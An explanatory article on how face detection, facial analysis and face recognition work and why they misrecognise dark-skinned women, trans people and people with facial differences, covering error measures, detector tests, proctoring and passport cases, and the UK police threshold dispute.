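# Misrecognition of faces and appearance labels for marginalised groups in computer vision

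## What these systems do and how their mistakes are counted

Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images, and the human face is one of its oldest subjects. Software now unlocks phones by checking the owner's face, compares travellers with their passport photos, searches mugshot databases for police, and estimates the age and sex of shoppers. Its mistakes fall unevenly, and women with dark skin, ethnic minorities, trans and non-binary people and people with facial differences can experience more of them or different kinds. These groups are marginalised, meaning that they have less social power because of race, gender, disability or a similar trait, and systems designed around other people often serve them poorly.

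Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Recognition Technologies*, a primer for lay readers, sort the software by what it does. Face detection determines whether there is a face in the image, and where. Facial analysis gives the face a label, such as "female", "34" or "happy". Face recognition determines whose face it is by comparing it with stored images. Analysis and recognition both depend on detection, so neither can process a face that the detector misses.

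### One photo, step by step

Suppose a camera in a railway station photographs a woman. In a typical current system, as described in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026), the scene enters as about 2 million pixel values. A detector locates the face and five landmarks, usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then aligns the face by rotating, cropping and shrinking it until the landmarks sit in standard positions, which leaves a square of 112 by 112 pixels, or 12,544 in all. At that size single hairs and skin pores vanish, and the scars and moles that a human examiner would use to tell identical twins apart often do too, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine.

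A neural network, a program that learns its calculations from examples, turns the square into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (512 in da Hora's case). Developers train the network on photos labelled with identities, adjusting it until two photos of the same person give similar lists and photos of different people give dissimilar ones. The woman in the station was probably not in the training photos, but the network produces an embedding for any face.

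To say whose face it is, the system needs a second embedding to set beside hers. It calculates a similarity score from the two, commonly from the angle between them. If *a* and *b* are the two lists, treated as arrows in a space of 512 dimensions, the score is

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge. No two photos of a person are identical, so the system cannot demand a perfect score in the way that it demands an exact password. Its owner sets a threshold instead, and the system reports a match when the score reaches it. The score is not a probability. The National Academies list developers' scales that run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 19,000 and from 2 to 3, and an operator who reads 0.9 as "90 per cent certain" is mistaken.

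Verification compares the new image, called the probe, with one claimed identity (1:1), as when a ticket gate checks a woman against the photo on her travel pass. Identification searches a whole reference database (1:N), which operators call a watchlist when the search runs live. Police investigators usually run identification with no threshold, so the system returns a fixed number of the closest faces, say 50, whether or not the person is in the database. An officer then picks one or rejects them all.

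In facial analysis, a classifier takes a single photo and outputs one of the labels its developers gave it, or a number if the task is to estimate age.

### Recognition is not analysis

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report from the US standards institute NIST (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), stresses that developers build a classifier around the classes it will output, while a recognition algorithm contains no list of people. An error rate measured for one therefore does not apply to the other. If a classifier labels a Black woman male, it has misclassified one image, but that mistake does not show whether a recognition algorithm would confuse her with another woman. That depends on how close the two women's embeddings are and on the threshold the system's owner has set.

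Press reports have confused facial analysis with facial recognition for years, most often over Gender Shades, a 2018 study of software that labels faces male or female, which many people cited as proof that face recognition is biased. The trade publication Biometric Update describes a smaller case in *Facial analysis still biased, press still confusing it with facial recognition*. Lauren Rhue of the University of Maryland audited the emotion-recognition features of three commercial services, testing what feelings they attributed to faces. A Baltimore Sun article about the audit used the term "facial recognition" six times and drew a parallel with the Port of Baltimore, which did not use emotion recognition to match faces. A reader could easily have concluded that Rhue had tested how often such systems confuse one person with another.

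This distinction is sound, though it also suits the biometrics industry because it separates a notorious result from the product that most of its customers buy. It doesn't show that face recognition is free of similar problems. Both kinds of software rely on cameras and detectors, and both learn from large collections of labelled photos. Grother and colleagues themselves took the gender studies as a warning that group membership can strongly affect software that processes faces. Specialists also disagree about terms. Buolamwini and colleagues use "facial recognition technologies" for all three jobs, including detection, whereas the National Academies consider that wider use confusing.

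### What "misrecognition" covers

A computer vision system can fail to detect a person, mistake them for someone else, or put them in a category that is wrong or that should not exist.

A system can first miss a face at the camera or the detector. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, found notably lower detection performance on the faces of Black people, so the problem is not limited to older software. Even when a face is detected, the matcher can fail to connect it with the person's own stored photo. At an automated gate, either error leaves a traveller in front of a closed barrier.

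A face recognition system can mistake one person for another when it compares their faces. If a woman's face embedding lies close to that of someone on a station's watchlist, the system may report a match and guards may stop her. A classifier cannot make this error because it does not compare her with anyone else.

Classifiers can assign wrong labels, such as "male" for a trans woman or "adult" for a fifteen-year-old boy. Software that offers only "male" and "female" will mislabel any non-binary person. Buolamwini and colleagues point out that gender, race and ethnicity are socially constructed, with meanings that differ between societies and over time, but that developers still sort people by their own notions of them. They also note that the label "happy" usually means only that the software detected a smile, which developers often trained it to do using paid actors, and that people can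 smile without feeling happy. The National Academies describe attempts to read criminality or sexuality from a face as debunked and as unethical pseudoscience. Reporting an accuracy figure for such a label is itself harmful because it implies that a face could reveal these traits.

da Hora goes further and objects to the conversion itself. In her account the harm lies in replacing a living face with a numerical proxy and giving the proxy institutional authority, so that a matcher with no errors would still do wrong. No error count could settle that dispute. What error counts can establish is how often the mistakes happen, and to whom.

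### The error measures

To test verification, researchers collect scores for many pairs of photos that show one person and many pairs that show two. At a threshold *T*, the false match rate and the false non-match rate are

FMR(T) = different-person pairs scoring T or more ÷ all different-person pairs

FNMR(T) = same-person pairs scoring below T ÷ all same-person pairs

A false match is a false positive and a false non-match is a false negative. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Buolamwini and colleagues show this with five pairs of photos and four thresholds. The strictest threshold produces no false matches but rejects two genuine matches, and none of the four classifies every pair correctly.

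Identification has its own versions. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are *not* in the database that nevertheless return somebody. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people who *are* in it that return the right entry. Database size matters a great deal here. If a search amounted to N independent comparisons, then

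FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

and a false match rate of one in 10,000, which sounds tiny, would give a false alarm in about 63 per cent of searches against 10,000 faces. Owners of large databases set stricter thresholds for this reason. The formula is only a guide, because some search algorithms do not work by repeated one-to-one comparison, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running page of test results, warns that testers must measure those separately.

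An invented example shows what a single accuracy figure can hide. A watchlist camera runs 1,000 searches on people from group A and 1,000 on people from group B. In each group, 100 people are on the watchlist and 900 are not. In this example, the system never confuses one listed person with another.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list, but missed | 27 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 30 of 200 |
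| Not on the list, but matched | 3 of 900 | 27 of 900 | 30 of 1,800 |
| Correct results | 970 of 1,000 | 970 of 1,000 | 1,940 of 2,000 |

The system is 97 per cent accurate for both groups, and the vendor can truthfully advertise this. But an innocent person in group B is nine times as likely to set off an alarm as one in group A, with an FPIR of 3 per cent compared with 0.33 per cent. The TPIR is 97 per cent in group B and 73 per cent in group A. The pooled FPIR of 1.7 per cent is not the rate for either group.

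Accuracy also depends on what share of the crowd is on the watchlist. With the same software and error rates, but only one person in every 1,000 on the watchlist, group A's accuracy rises to 99.6 per cent while group B's stays at 97 per cent.

The National Academies report that the leading algorithms of 2023 returned the right entry in 99.9 per cent of searches through 12 million mugshots. These searches were for people who were in the database and had been photographed under mostly ideal conditions, so the figure doesn't measure how often the same software would match someone who isn't in the database. A test can also overstate a system's accuracy by leaving out everyone whose face the camera or detector failed to capture. Grother and colleagues therefore ask researchers to name the stage at which a failure occurred and to report both kinds of error for every group at one threshold, since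 nearly all working systems apply one threshold to everybody.

### Groups within groups

Breaking results down by sex and then by race can still hide disparities between groups defined by both. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population split evenly by sex and, independently, evenly between Black and white people. A classifier gives the positive label only to Black men and white women. Men and women each receive it half the time, as do Black and white people, so checking either trait alone shows no disparity even though Black women never receive the label.

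*Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989), the essay that gave intersectionality its name, discusses a lawsuit that five Black women brought against General Motors over layoffs by seniority. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, so the plaintiffs had little seniority to protect them. The court saw no sex discrimination because General Motors had been hiring women for years, although those women were white. It also dismissed the race claim, recommending that the plaintiffs join another suit, and would not let them bring a claim as Black women.

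Crenshaw argues that Black women sometimes experience discrimination that is not the sum of what white women and Black men experience. For face software, this means that the error rate for Black women has to be measured directly, because it can't be worked out from the rates for women and for Black people.

Small subgroups supply little data for measuring errors. Crenshaw describes another plaintiff, in a suit against Hughes Helicopters, whom the court confined to statistics on Black women alone, which left her with a sample too small to prove anything. Software testers have the same problem. If 300 independent comparisons within a subgroup produce no errors, the true rate could still be around 1 per cent, so the test cannot show that the software meets an operator's target of one false match in 10,000. Each further yes-or-no trait doubles the number of subgroups. If the subgroups are narrow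 enough, some group will always look badly served; Kearns and colleagues note that one could even define a group as the people whom the software got wrong. They restrict their audits to subgroups that fairly simple rules can describe. *CIFA* (2026) proposes an auditing method that crosses demographic groups with the context of the image and looks for the worst-served combination, on the premise that a model can look fair group by group and still fail one group in particular conditions.

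### From hand-marked photos to tests by group

Woodrow Bledsoe and colleagues at the firm Panoramic Research began work on computer face recognition in the mid-1960s. A person marked the landmarks on each photo by hand, and the computer compared 20 distances, such as the width of the mouth. Takeo Kanade automated the marking in a 1973 thesis. Around 1990 researchers turned from distances to whole images and found that about 100 numbers could represent a face of 4,096 pixels, an early form of today's embedding. In 2014 researchers at Facebook trained a deep neural network on 800 to 1,200 photos of each of 4,030 people. Over the next decade most suppliers replaced their hand-designed methods with networks of this kind.

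Face datasets also grew. *About Face* (2021), a survey of 133 datasets created between 1976 and 2019, counts 145 million images of 17.7 million people in total; the smallest dataset held 54 images of four people. Testing by demographic group began late; the National Academies date the first such study to 2003, when NIST compared accuracy by sex and age. *Gender Shades* brought the subject to wide public attention in 2018. In 2019, Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people, counting false positives and false negatives separately by sex, age, and race or country of birth.

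## Why cameras and face detectors miss some faces

A missed face can start with the camera, which may record too little detail for any detector to use.

### Exposure and skin

A camera on automatic settings measures the light from the whole scene, often with extra weight on the centre, and chooses an exposure that brings the average to a middle tone. Suppose two people are photographed separately against a pale wall that reflects 80 per cent of the light, and each face fills a fifth of the frame. One person's skin reflects 40 per cent of the light and the other's 10 per cent. If the camera brings the average to 18 per cent of the sensor's maximum, the lighter face registers at 10 per cent of the maximum and the darker one at under 3 per cent. A shadow beside the nose that halves the light then changes the reading by 5 percentage points on the lighter face and by about 1.4 on the darker one.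 Random noise in the readings hides the smaller change more easily, and brightening the picture afterwards brightens the noise too.

Against a dark background, the camera instead lets in more light, and pale skin can reach the sensor's maximum, where all detail disappears. Many cameras now set the exposure from the face itself, but only after a detector has found it.

Film had a similar problem for a different reason. For decades photo labs calibrated their colour printing against Kodak reference cards that showed a white woman, so a print could meet the lab's standard and still leave dark skin without detail. PetaPixel's *UK Passport Photo Checker Shows Bias Against Dark-Skinned Women* (2020) treats today's failures as a continuation of that history. Sirotin (2021), who tests biometric systems, also links the effect of skin lightness to the camera sensor. Sirotin's slides suggest better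 lighting, colour balance and dynamic range (the span from the darkest to the brightest tone that a camera can record at once). These remedies matter for face matching too, because poor images also cause matching errors.

### How a detector scores an image

The classic face detector in OpenCV, a free computer-vision library, is the Haar cascade. It follows a method that Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in the early 2000s. The program slides a square window across the image at many sizes. At each position it subtracts the total brightness of one rectangle from that of its neighbour. On most faces the band across the eyes is darker than the cheeks, and the bridge of the nose is brighter than the eyes on either side. The program makes many such comparisons in stages, each with its own cut-off, and rejects a window as soon as it fails a stage. It also rescales the contrast in each window,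 which compensates for an evenly dim picture but can't restore detail that the camera never recorded.

The standard detector in Dlib, another free library, tallies the directions of the edges in each window and combines them into one weighted score. Most newer detectors are neural networks that give each candidate box a confidence score. All of these detectors discard any candidate that scores below the cut-off, and a person whose face is discarded may see only a "face not found" message. A lower cut-off would recover some of these faces, but it would also mark things that aren't faces, such as patches of wallpaper.

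Tattoos and face paint can lower the confidence score a detector gives a face. In *Impact of Facial Tattoos and Paintings on Face Recognition Systems* (2021), the scores from three detectors fell as ink or paint covered more of the face, and sometimes the highest-scoring box was not on the face.

### The kiosk test

*Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest measurement of detector failure on dark skin. In the study, 624 volunteers used two kiosks that were in limited service and due for wide deployment in travel processing. The researchers measured the lightness of each person's skin with an instrument held to the temples. Kiosk A, which had a proprietary detector, failed to get a usable photo of 2 people. Kiosk B, which used OpenCV's Haar cascade, failed with 44, or 7 per cent.

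To see whether the detector was responsible, the researchers ran three free detectors on the photos from kiosk A and on enrolment photos, for which the same volunteers had posed against a grey background without glasses or head coverings.

| Detector | Faces missed in enrolment photos | Faces missed in kiosk A photos |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV Haar cascade | 0.32% | 8.36% |
| Dlib | 0% | 4.02% |
| Neural network | 0% | 0% |

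In the kiosk photos, OpenCV missed faces with darker skin far more often than faces with lighter skin. A statistical model that held glasses and head coverings constant estimated OpenCV's failure rate at 24.34 per cent for the darkest skin in the sample and 0.28 per cent for the lightest.

Biometric Update's *Facial recognition systems based on older methods show high levels of bias* quotes a LinkedIn post in which John Howard, one of the study's researchers, put OpenCV's skin-tone bias at "almost 10x" and asked developers not to use it on faces in public-facing applications. The paper doesn't give that ratio, and the size of the gap depends heavily on which people are compared. The modelled failure rates at the extremes differ 87-fold, though the higher rate, 24 per cent, has a standard error of 8 percentage points. Kiosk B's failure rate was a little over twice as high for Black volunteers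 (9.4 per cent) as for white volunteers (4.0 per cent). Skin lightness predicted failure better than self-reported race did, and the researchers think this is probably because of how lightness interacts with camera optics.

Biometric Update's article suggests that the older detectors were trained mostly on light-skinned faces. That may be part of the explanation, but Cook and colleagues did not test it, and OpenCV found all but two of the same people in the enrolment photos. Using either a stronger detector or a controlled photo removed nearly all of the failures.

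The neural network that missed no faces in 622 photos has model files dating from 2018 or earlier, and developers can run it from within OpenCV. Its true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.5 per cent, and higher for people with the darkest skin, because few of them were among the volunteers. Cook and colleagues want the old detectors removed from the standard libraries, because beginners meet them in tutorials and buyers of biometric systems rarely ask about detection. Dlib instead failed more often on taller volunteers. Its modelled failure rate ran from 0.02 per cent for the shortest to 22.8 per cent for the tallest, which may have more to do with where the camera was mounted than with their faces.

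Newer detectors have had mixed results in other tests. In *FairDeFace* (2025), a neural detector called MTCNN found nearly every face in every dataset, while OpenCV missed Black men most often. *SynPAIN* (2025) tested FaceReader, a commercial program for analysing expressions, on computer-generated portraits. FaceReader found no face in 11.4 per cent of the portraits of Black people and 1.0 per cent of those of white people. Some portraits showed people in pain, which also raised the failure rate, so these figures are not estimates for ordinary photos of real people. They do show that a paid product can have the same kind of gap. According to Moussi and colleagues, earlier studies disagree on whether detectors miss more women or more men, but consistently find that detectors do worse on dark-skinned people.

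### Online exams

Proctoring software monitors students through their webcams during an exam and may flag a student as suspicious when the detector finds no face. Yoder-Himes and colleagues studied these flags in *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022). According to the summary in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), they found that the software flagged women with darker skin significantly more often than men or lighter-skinned women.

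The dispute centred on Proctorio, a widely used exam-monitoring program. In 2021 the news site Motherboard reported that Akash Satheesan had linked Proctorio to OpenCV and tested OpenCV's detectors on FairFace, a public collection of face photos labelled by race. The detectors missed 57 per cent of Black faces, 40 per cent of white faces and 33 per cent of Latino faces, according to the text of the report in downes.ca's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces*. Proctorio (2023) replied that FairFace includes children, cartoons and partial side views, but no webcam images. This is a fair objection to the absolute rates, since a detector that missed 40 per cent of white students would be unusable in an exam. It is a weaker explanation for the gap between groups, and Cook and colleagues later found an OpenCV gap in the same direction with live volunteers.

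Robin Pocornie, a master's student in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, took exams with Proctorio in 2020–21. She said it kept showing "face not found" or "room too dark", and that she had to sit with a lamp shining in her face. She filed a complaint against the university with the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In December 2022 the Institute accepted that she had established a suspicion of algorithmic discrimination. Privacy-Web's *Eerste keer vermoeden van algoritmische discriminatie succesvol onderbouwd* reported that the Institute gave the university ten weeks to disprove it.

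In October 2023, the Institute ruled that VU's use of the software had not discriminated against Pocornie. It found that she had not had more problems than other students and that hers came from causes such as a poor connection and her glasses (Times Higher Education, *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'*, 2023). The Institute added that such software might still discriminate in other situations, but it did not fault VU for relying on Proctorio's own assurances under the pressure of the pandemic. It also ruled that VU had discriminated by taking seven months to deal with her complaint, according to the university's newspaper (Ad Valvas, *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*). VU apologised. Proctorio's founder, Mike Olsen, then announced in *Our Commitment to Our Principles* that the company was ending its contract with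 VU because of how the university had handled the complaint.

Glasses and skin tone can jointly explain a detection failure. The coefficients that Cook and colleagues published for OpenCV imply that glasses raise the failure rate from 0.7 to 4.7 per cent for someone whose skin is one standard deviation lighter than average, and from 4.7 to 27 per cent for someone whose skin is one standard deviation darker. The model assumes that glasses multiply the odds of failure equally for everyone, and it describes a kiosk camera rather than Pocornie's laptop, so it can't show what happened in her case. But even if her glasses caused the trouble, a white student in the same glasses might not have had it. Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws* concedes that face detection depends on lighting.

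Proctoring software would still fail some students if it detected every face, because of the exam rules it enforces. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) collects cases in which the software detected the student and then penalised what the student did. The software flags neurodivergent students for looking away or for stimming (repetitive, self-soothing movements). It ejected one disabled student from a test for using a zoom function. Others could not leave the room when they needed to for medical reasons.

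### Passport photos

The UK's online passport service checks an uploaded photo against rules on expression, pose and image quality. The Home Office knew before launch that people with very light or very dark skin had difficulty getting a photo accepted, but it judged overall performance "sufficient to deploy", according to documents quoted in the BBC's *Passport facial recognition checks fail to work with dark skin*. Joshua Bada, a young Black man, had his photo rejected because the software mistook his lips for an open mouth. The software had found his mouth but applied a rule to it wrongly, which is a different failure from missing a face.

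In 2020 the BBC ran more than 1,000 photos of politicians through the checker. AI Incident Database, which keeps a copy of the investigation, also records the Home Office's reply that over nine million people had used the service and that its systems were improving. PetaPixel lists the rejection rates:

| | Darker skin | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 22% | 14% |
| Men | 15% | 9% |

Applicants can override the check and submit the photo anyway, but the website warns that a substandard photo may cause problems with their application. DIGIT reported a concern that this warning would deter people from using the override.

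### Facial differences

Researchers have tested face software far less on people with birthmarks, burns, craniofacial conditions or facial paralysis. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019) could only hypothesise that such software might fail people with cleft lip, Down syndrome and similar conditions.

Gurkan and Suchow (2021), in *Evaluation of Human and Machine Face Detection*, came closest to testing this for detectors. They collected 1,000 sharp, unobstructed photos of people with unusual appearances, including 267 of people with genetic disorders and 58 of people injured in severe accidents. A detector succeeded if its box overlapped enough with the one human annotators had drawn. Amazon's Rekognition scored 95 per cent, the same as individual humans, but Microsoft's Azure scored 57 per cent and OpenCV's Haar cascade 34 per cent. MTCNN, which was nearly perfect in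 *FairDeFace*, scored 77 per cent. These scores are for the 2021 versions of the products. The collection also includes tattooed people, followers of fashions and members of 25 cultural groups. The paper doesn't score any group separately, so its results don't give a miss rate for people with burns or a cleft lip. Rekognition found the most faces, but it misplaced the five facial landmarks by an average of 16 per cent of the face's size, which could disrupt the alignment step.

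Face recognition can also fail when the photo is good. For *Testing the Performance of Face Recognition for People with Down Syndrome*, Rathgeb, Ibsen and colleagues (2024) gathered images of 98 people with Down syndrome. The images scored normally for quality, but recognition was significantly worse, mostly because the algorithms were more likely to mistake one person for another.

Evidence of how these failures affect daily life comes mainly from testimony. Face Equality International's *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* (2024) surveyed people with facial differences and received 60 usable responses. Of those who had tried each technology, 27 per cent said passport e-gates always worked and 12 per cent said they never did, while 14 per cent said bank apps never worked and 8 per cent said the same of phone unlocking. The campaign group does not claim that its sample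 is representative. The survey also had no comparison group, which matters because e-gates reject other travellers too.

Three individual accounts describe failures that better exposure would not have prevented. One person with a small, receding jaw could not set up face unlocking because the phone kept prompting them to raise their chin. Another said that passport photo booths never work because they treat a partly closed eye as a blink. A third could not complete a pre-employment check because identity apps did not accept their face as real. The group suspects that liveness detection, which checks that a living person is in front of the camera, is partly to blame. It sometimes requires a blink, which some people with facial paralysis cannot perform.

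### Another way through

More recent reporting extends the same complaints to public services. In *Failures in Face Recognition*, the security writer Bruce Schneier discusses a WIRED article whose interviewees could not use some services because face verification failed. He blames engineers for considering too narrow a range of faces and wants backup systems that are easy to reach. In *Facial Recognition Technology Challenges for People with Facial Differences*, Tess Buckley asks for more varied training data and alternatives such as fingerprint or voice recognition.

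Training on more varied data should help a detector find faces with a birthmark or an unusual jaw. It won't help people who can't meet a rule that requires two open eyes, so someone has to be able to waive the rule for them. Under HM Passport Office's *Photo standards*, British passport staff may make exceptions in certain cases, but a photo booth has no caseworker who can do this.

Switching to another biometric won't work for everyone. One of the survey's respondents, who had given up on face checks for banking, cannot use fingerprint recognition either. For blind people, the obstacle is often the instructions. Biometric Update's *AI fraud crackdown risks locking blind users out of biometric identity systems* reported in 2026 that blind participants in a study could use Apple's Face ID, which guides them by sound or vibration, but that the visual prompts of the identity service ID.me were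 effectively inaccessible to them. The usual fallback, a telephone call, is becoming less safe as voice cloning improves. Some agencies are also phasing out their alternatives to online checks while more people are finding that they need them.

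## Why one matching threshold gives groups different error rates

Nearly all face recognition systems in use apply one threshold to everybody, but similarity scores tend to be higher for some groups than for others, so the same threshold gives the groups different error rates.

### Two sets of scores

When a tester compares many pairs of photos and charts the scores, pairs of the same person mostly score high and pairs of different people mostly score low, so the chart has two humps. False negatives are the part of the same-person hump below the threshold, and false positives are the part of the different-person hump above it. If the humps overlap, every threshold produces at least one kind of error.

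In an invented example, similarity scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10 in each group. The average score is 0.30 in group A and 0.35 in group B. With a threshold of 0.60, the false match rate is 0.13 per cent in group A and 0.62 per cent in group B, so a small difference in the average makes false matches more than four times as common. Raising the threshold to 0.70 cuts the rates to 0.003 and 0.023 per cent, but group B's rate is now seven times group A's. The ratio grows because the higher threshold is further into the thin tails of the curves.

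NIST attributes differences in false positives to this kind of displacement, which occurs even with excellent photos. It may occur because developers trained the algorithm on too few faces from the group. False negatives depend much more on photo quality.

In a database search, a false positive usually involves a stranger from the same group as the person in the probe photo, so the risk also depends on how many people from that group are in the database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the example of a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, with a false match rate of one in 100,000 between women and one in 10 million between men. A woman who isn't in the database has an 18 per cent chance of falsely matching someone who is, compared with 0.8 per cent for a man, even though the database contains four times as many men.

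### The Cognitec test

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The searches use software from Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office and published the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (2025).

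The test used photos of 401 actors, extras and teenage police cadets. Some imitated custody portraits, and others were selfies or snapshots taken indoors and outdoors. The laboratory searched them against about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photos, with about 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. Because the groups were about the same size, none would get more false positives just because it had more entries.

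In 3,513 searches the person was in the database, and the software ranked the right entry first in 3,510 of them, or 99.91 per cent. This result was obtained with no threshold. At that setting, each of the 3,914 searches for people who were *not* in the database would also have returned a list of strangers.

| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right person returned, everyone** | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
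| **False positives, everyone** | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 9.9 per cent for women and 0.4 per cent for men. Asian men had a higher rate than Asian women, though chance could explain that difference. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2 per cent) than for those over 41 (0.1 per cent).

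The gap between Black women and Black men is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. The sample included 60 Black women, and given the standard error, their true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 15 per cent. The white rate of 0.04 per cent probably reflects a single false positive in about 1,600 searches. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. That ratio comes from dividing 9.9 by a rounded 0.1. At a threshold of 0.70 the ratio is under five, but the software is far worse for Black women at that setting because it returns a stranger in seven out of ten searches.

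In this kind of search, the probe shows an unknown suspect, and a false positive puts somebody in the database at risk. The laboratory therefore also worked out who would be wrongly returned. With a threshold of 0.70 and equal numbers of probes from all six groups, 37 per cent of the wrong top candidates were Black women and 4 per cent were white men. When the laboratory reweighted the probes to match arrest figures, Black women's share fell to 9 per cent and white men's rose to 29 per cent. The laboratory concluded that whom the police search for can matter more than the algorithm's own bias.

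That is a fair reading, but Black women make up only about 1 per cent of arrests in the six groups. Their excess share of wrong candidates comes partly from the test database, where they are a sixth of the entries. But without a threshold their share would be 4 per cent, so the threshold more than doubles it. The threshold also reduces the number of wrong candidates in every group.

### What a stricter threshold costs

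Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removes more than nine-tenths of the false positives and lowers the rate of correct matches by 1.6 percentage points. Raising it to 0.90 removes the remaining false positives but lowers the rate of correct matches by another 5.5 points. At 0.90 the software returns the right entry for 99.0 per cent of Asian men, but for only 90.1 per cent of Black women and 83.0 per cent of Black men. Black men lose the most correct matches, even though they had few false positives at 0.80 and the higher threshold mainly removes those of other groups.

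Whether a missed match causes harm depends on how the system is used. At a border gate, it delays the traveller. In a police search, it benefits a guilty suspect and may leave a victim without an answer or a missing person's relatives without news.

The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces, refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use. The Home Office says that at this threshold the software returns the right person in over 99 per cent of searches where that person is in the database. If this figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold is about 0.80 or looser, and the false positive rate for Black women in the test was at least 9.9 per cent. The Home Office says the disparity arises "in a limited set of circumstances".

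### The threshold that police chiefs raised and lowered again

Home Office tests in 2022 had already shown more false positives for women than for men. The minister Sarah Jones (2026) told Parliament in the written answer *Police: Biometrics* that the department received the laboratory's draft findings in March 2024. According to Wilding and Boffey, police chiefs learned of the bias that September, and their council ordered forces to use a higher threshold. The council's documents record that this greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex, but also cut the share of searches producing a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

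At 25,000 searches a month, a fall of that size means about 10,500 more searches that return nobody. The police treated these as lost leads, but the 56 per cent figure counts leads whether or not they identified the right person. On the laboratory's photos, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only 8 per cent of correct matches. If the same was true of searches of the national database, most of the results that disappeared were false matches.

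They may not behave that way, because stills from security cameras are usually worse than the test photos. Poor images lower same-person scores, so a strict threshold would lose more genuine matches than it did in the laboratory. The national database is also about a hundred times the size of the test database, which gives every search more chances to find a similar-looking stranger. If comparisons were independent and the mix of people the same, a false positive rate of 0.2 per cent against 180,000 images would rise to 19 per cent against 19 million. Counting how many of the lost leads officers had confirmed as correct would settle the question, but Wilding and Boffey report no such count.

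Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, the police chiefs' lead on the database, defended the reversal as meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm, according to DESIblitz. The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every result, and that police treat it as intelligence, not evidence. Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The human checks may catch many errors, but they begin after the software has shown officers a disproportionate number of Black women.

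By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knew how many people they had questioned after a false match. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only that month. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that the Home Office and police bodies had not told the regulator earlier, despite regular contact. In March 2026 Jones told Parliament that the police inspectorate would examine whether the searches had led, or were likely to have led, to wrongful arrests.

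### The replacement

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) describes a test of it on the same photos and almost the same database. Idemia's scores use a different scale. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981, and the highest for a stranger was 3,051. The two ranges did not overlap, so any threshold between them returned the right person every time and never returned a stranger, whatever the group.

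Differences between groups reappeared when the laboratory moved the threshold outside that gap. The table compares false positive rates for the two algorithms at settings with roughly similar overall rates.

| | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% |
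| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Idemia's rates are much closer together, and the remaining differences at this setting are small enough to be due to chance. At a very strict threshold of 7,727, the software missed 9.8 per cent of Black women and 4.7 per cent of Black men, a statistically significant difference.

A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The department's own summary is more careful, stating that police can use the algorithm *at settings* with no significant variation between groups. The qualification matters because the gap between 3,051 and 3,981 is specific to this set of photos. A database of 19 million faces will contain closer lookalikes, which raises the highest stranger's score, while a blurred probe lowers the genuine match's score. The test photos had about 200 pixels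 between the eyes. The Home Office planned to test the algorithm in operational conditions in early 2026. Even if the gap closes in those conditions, the police would be starting from a much smaller disparity than Cognitec's.

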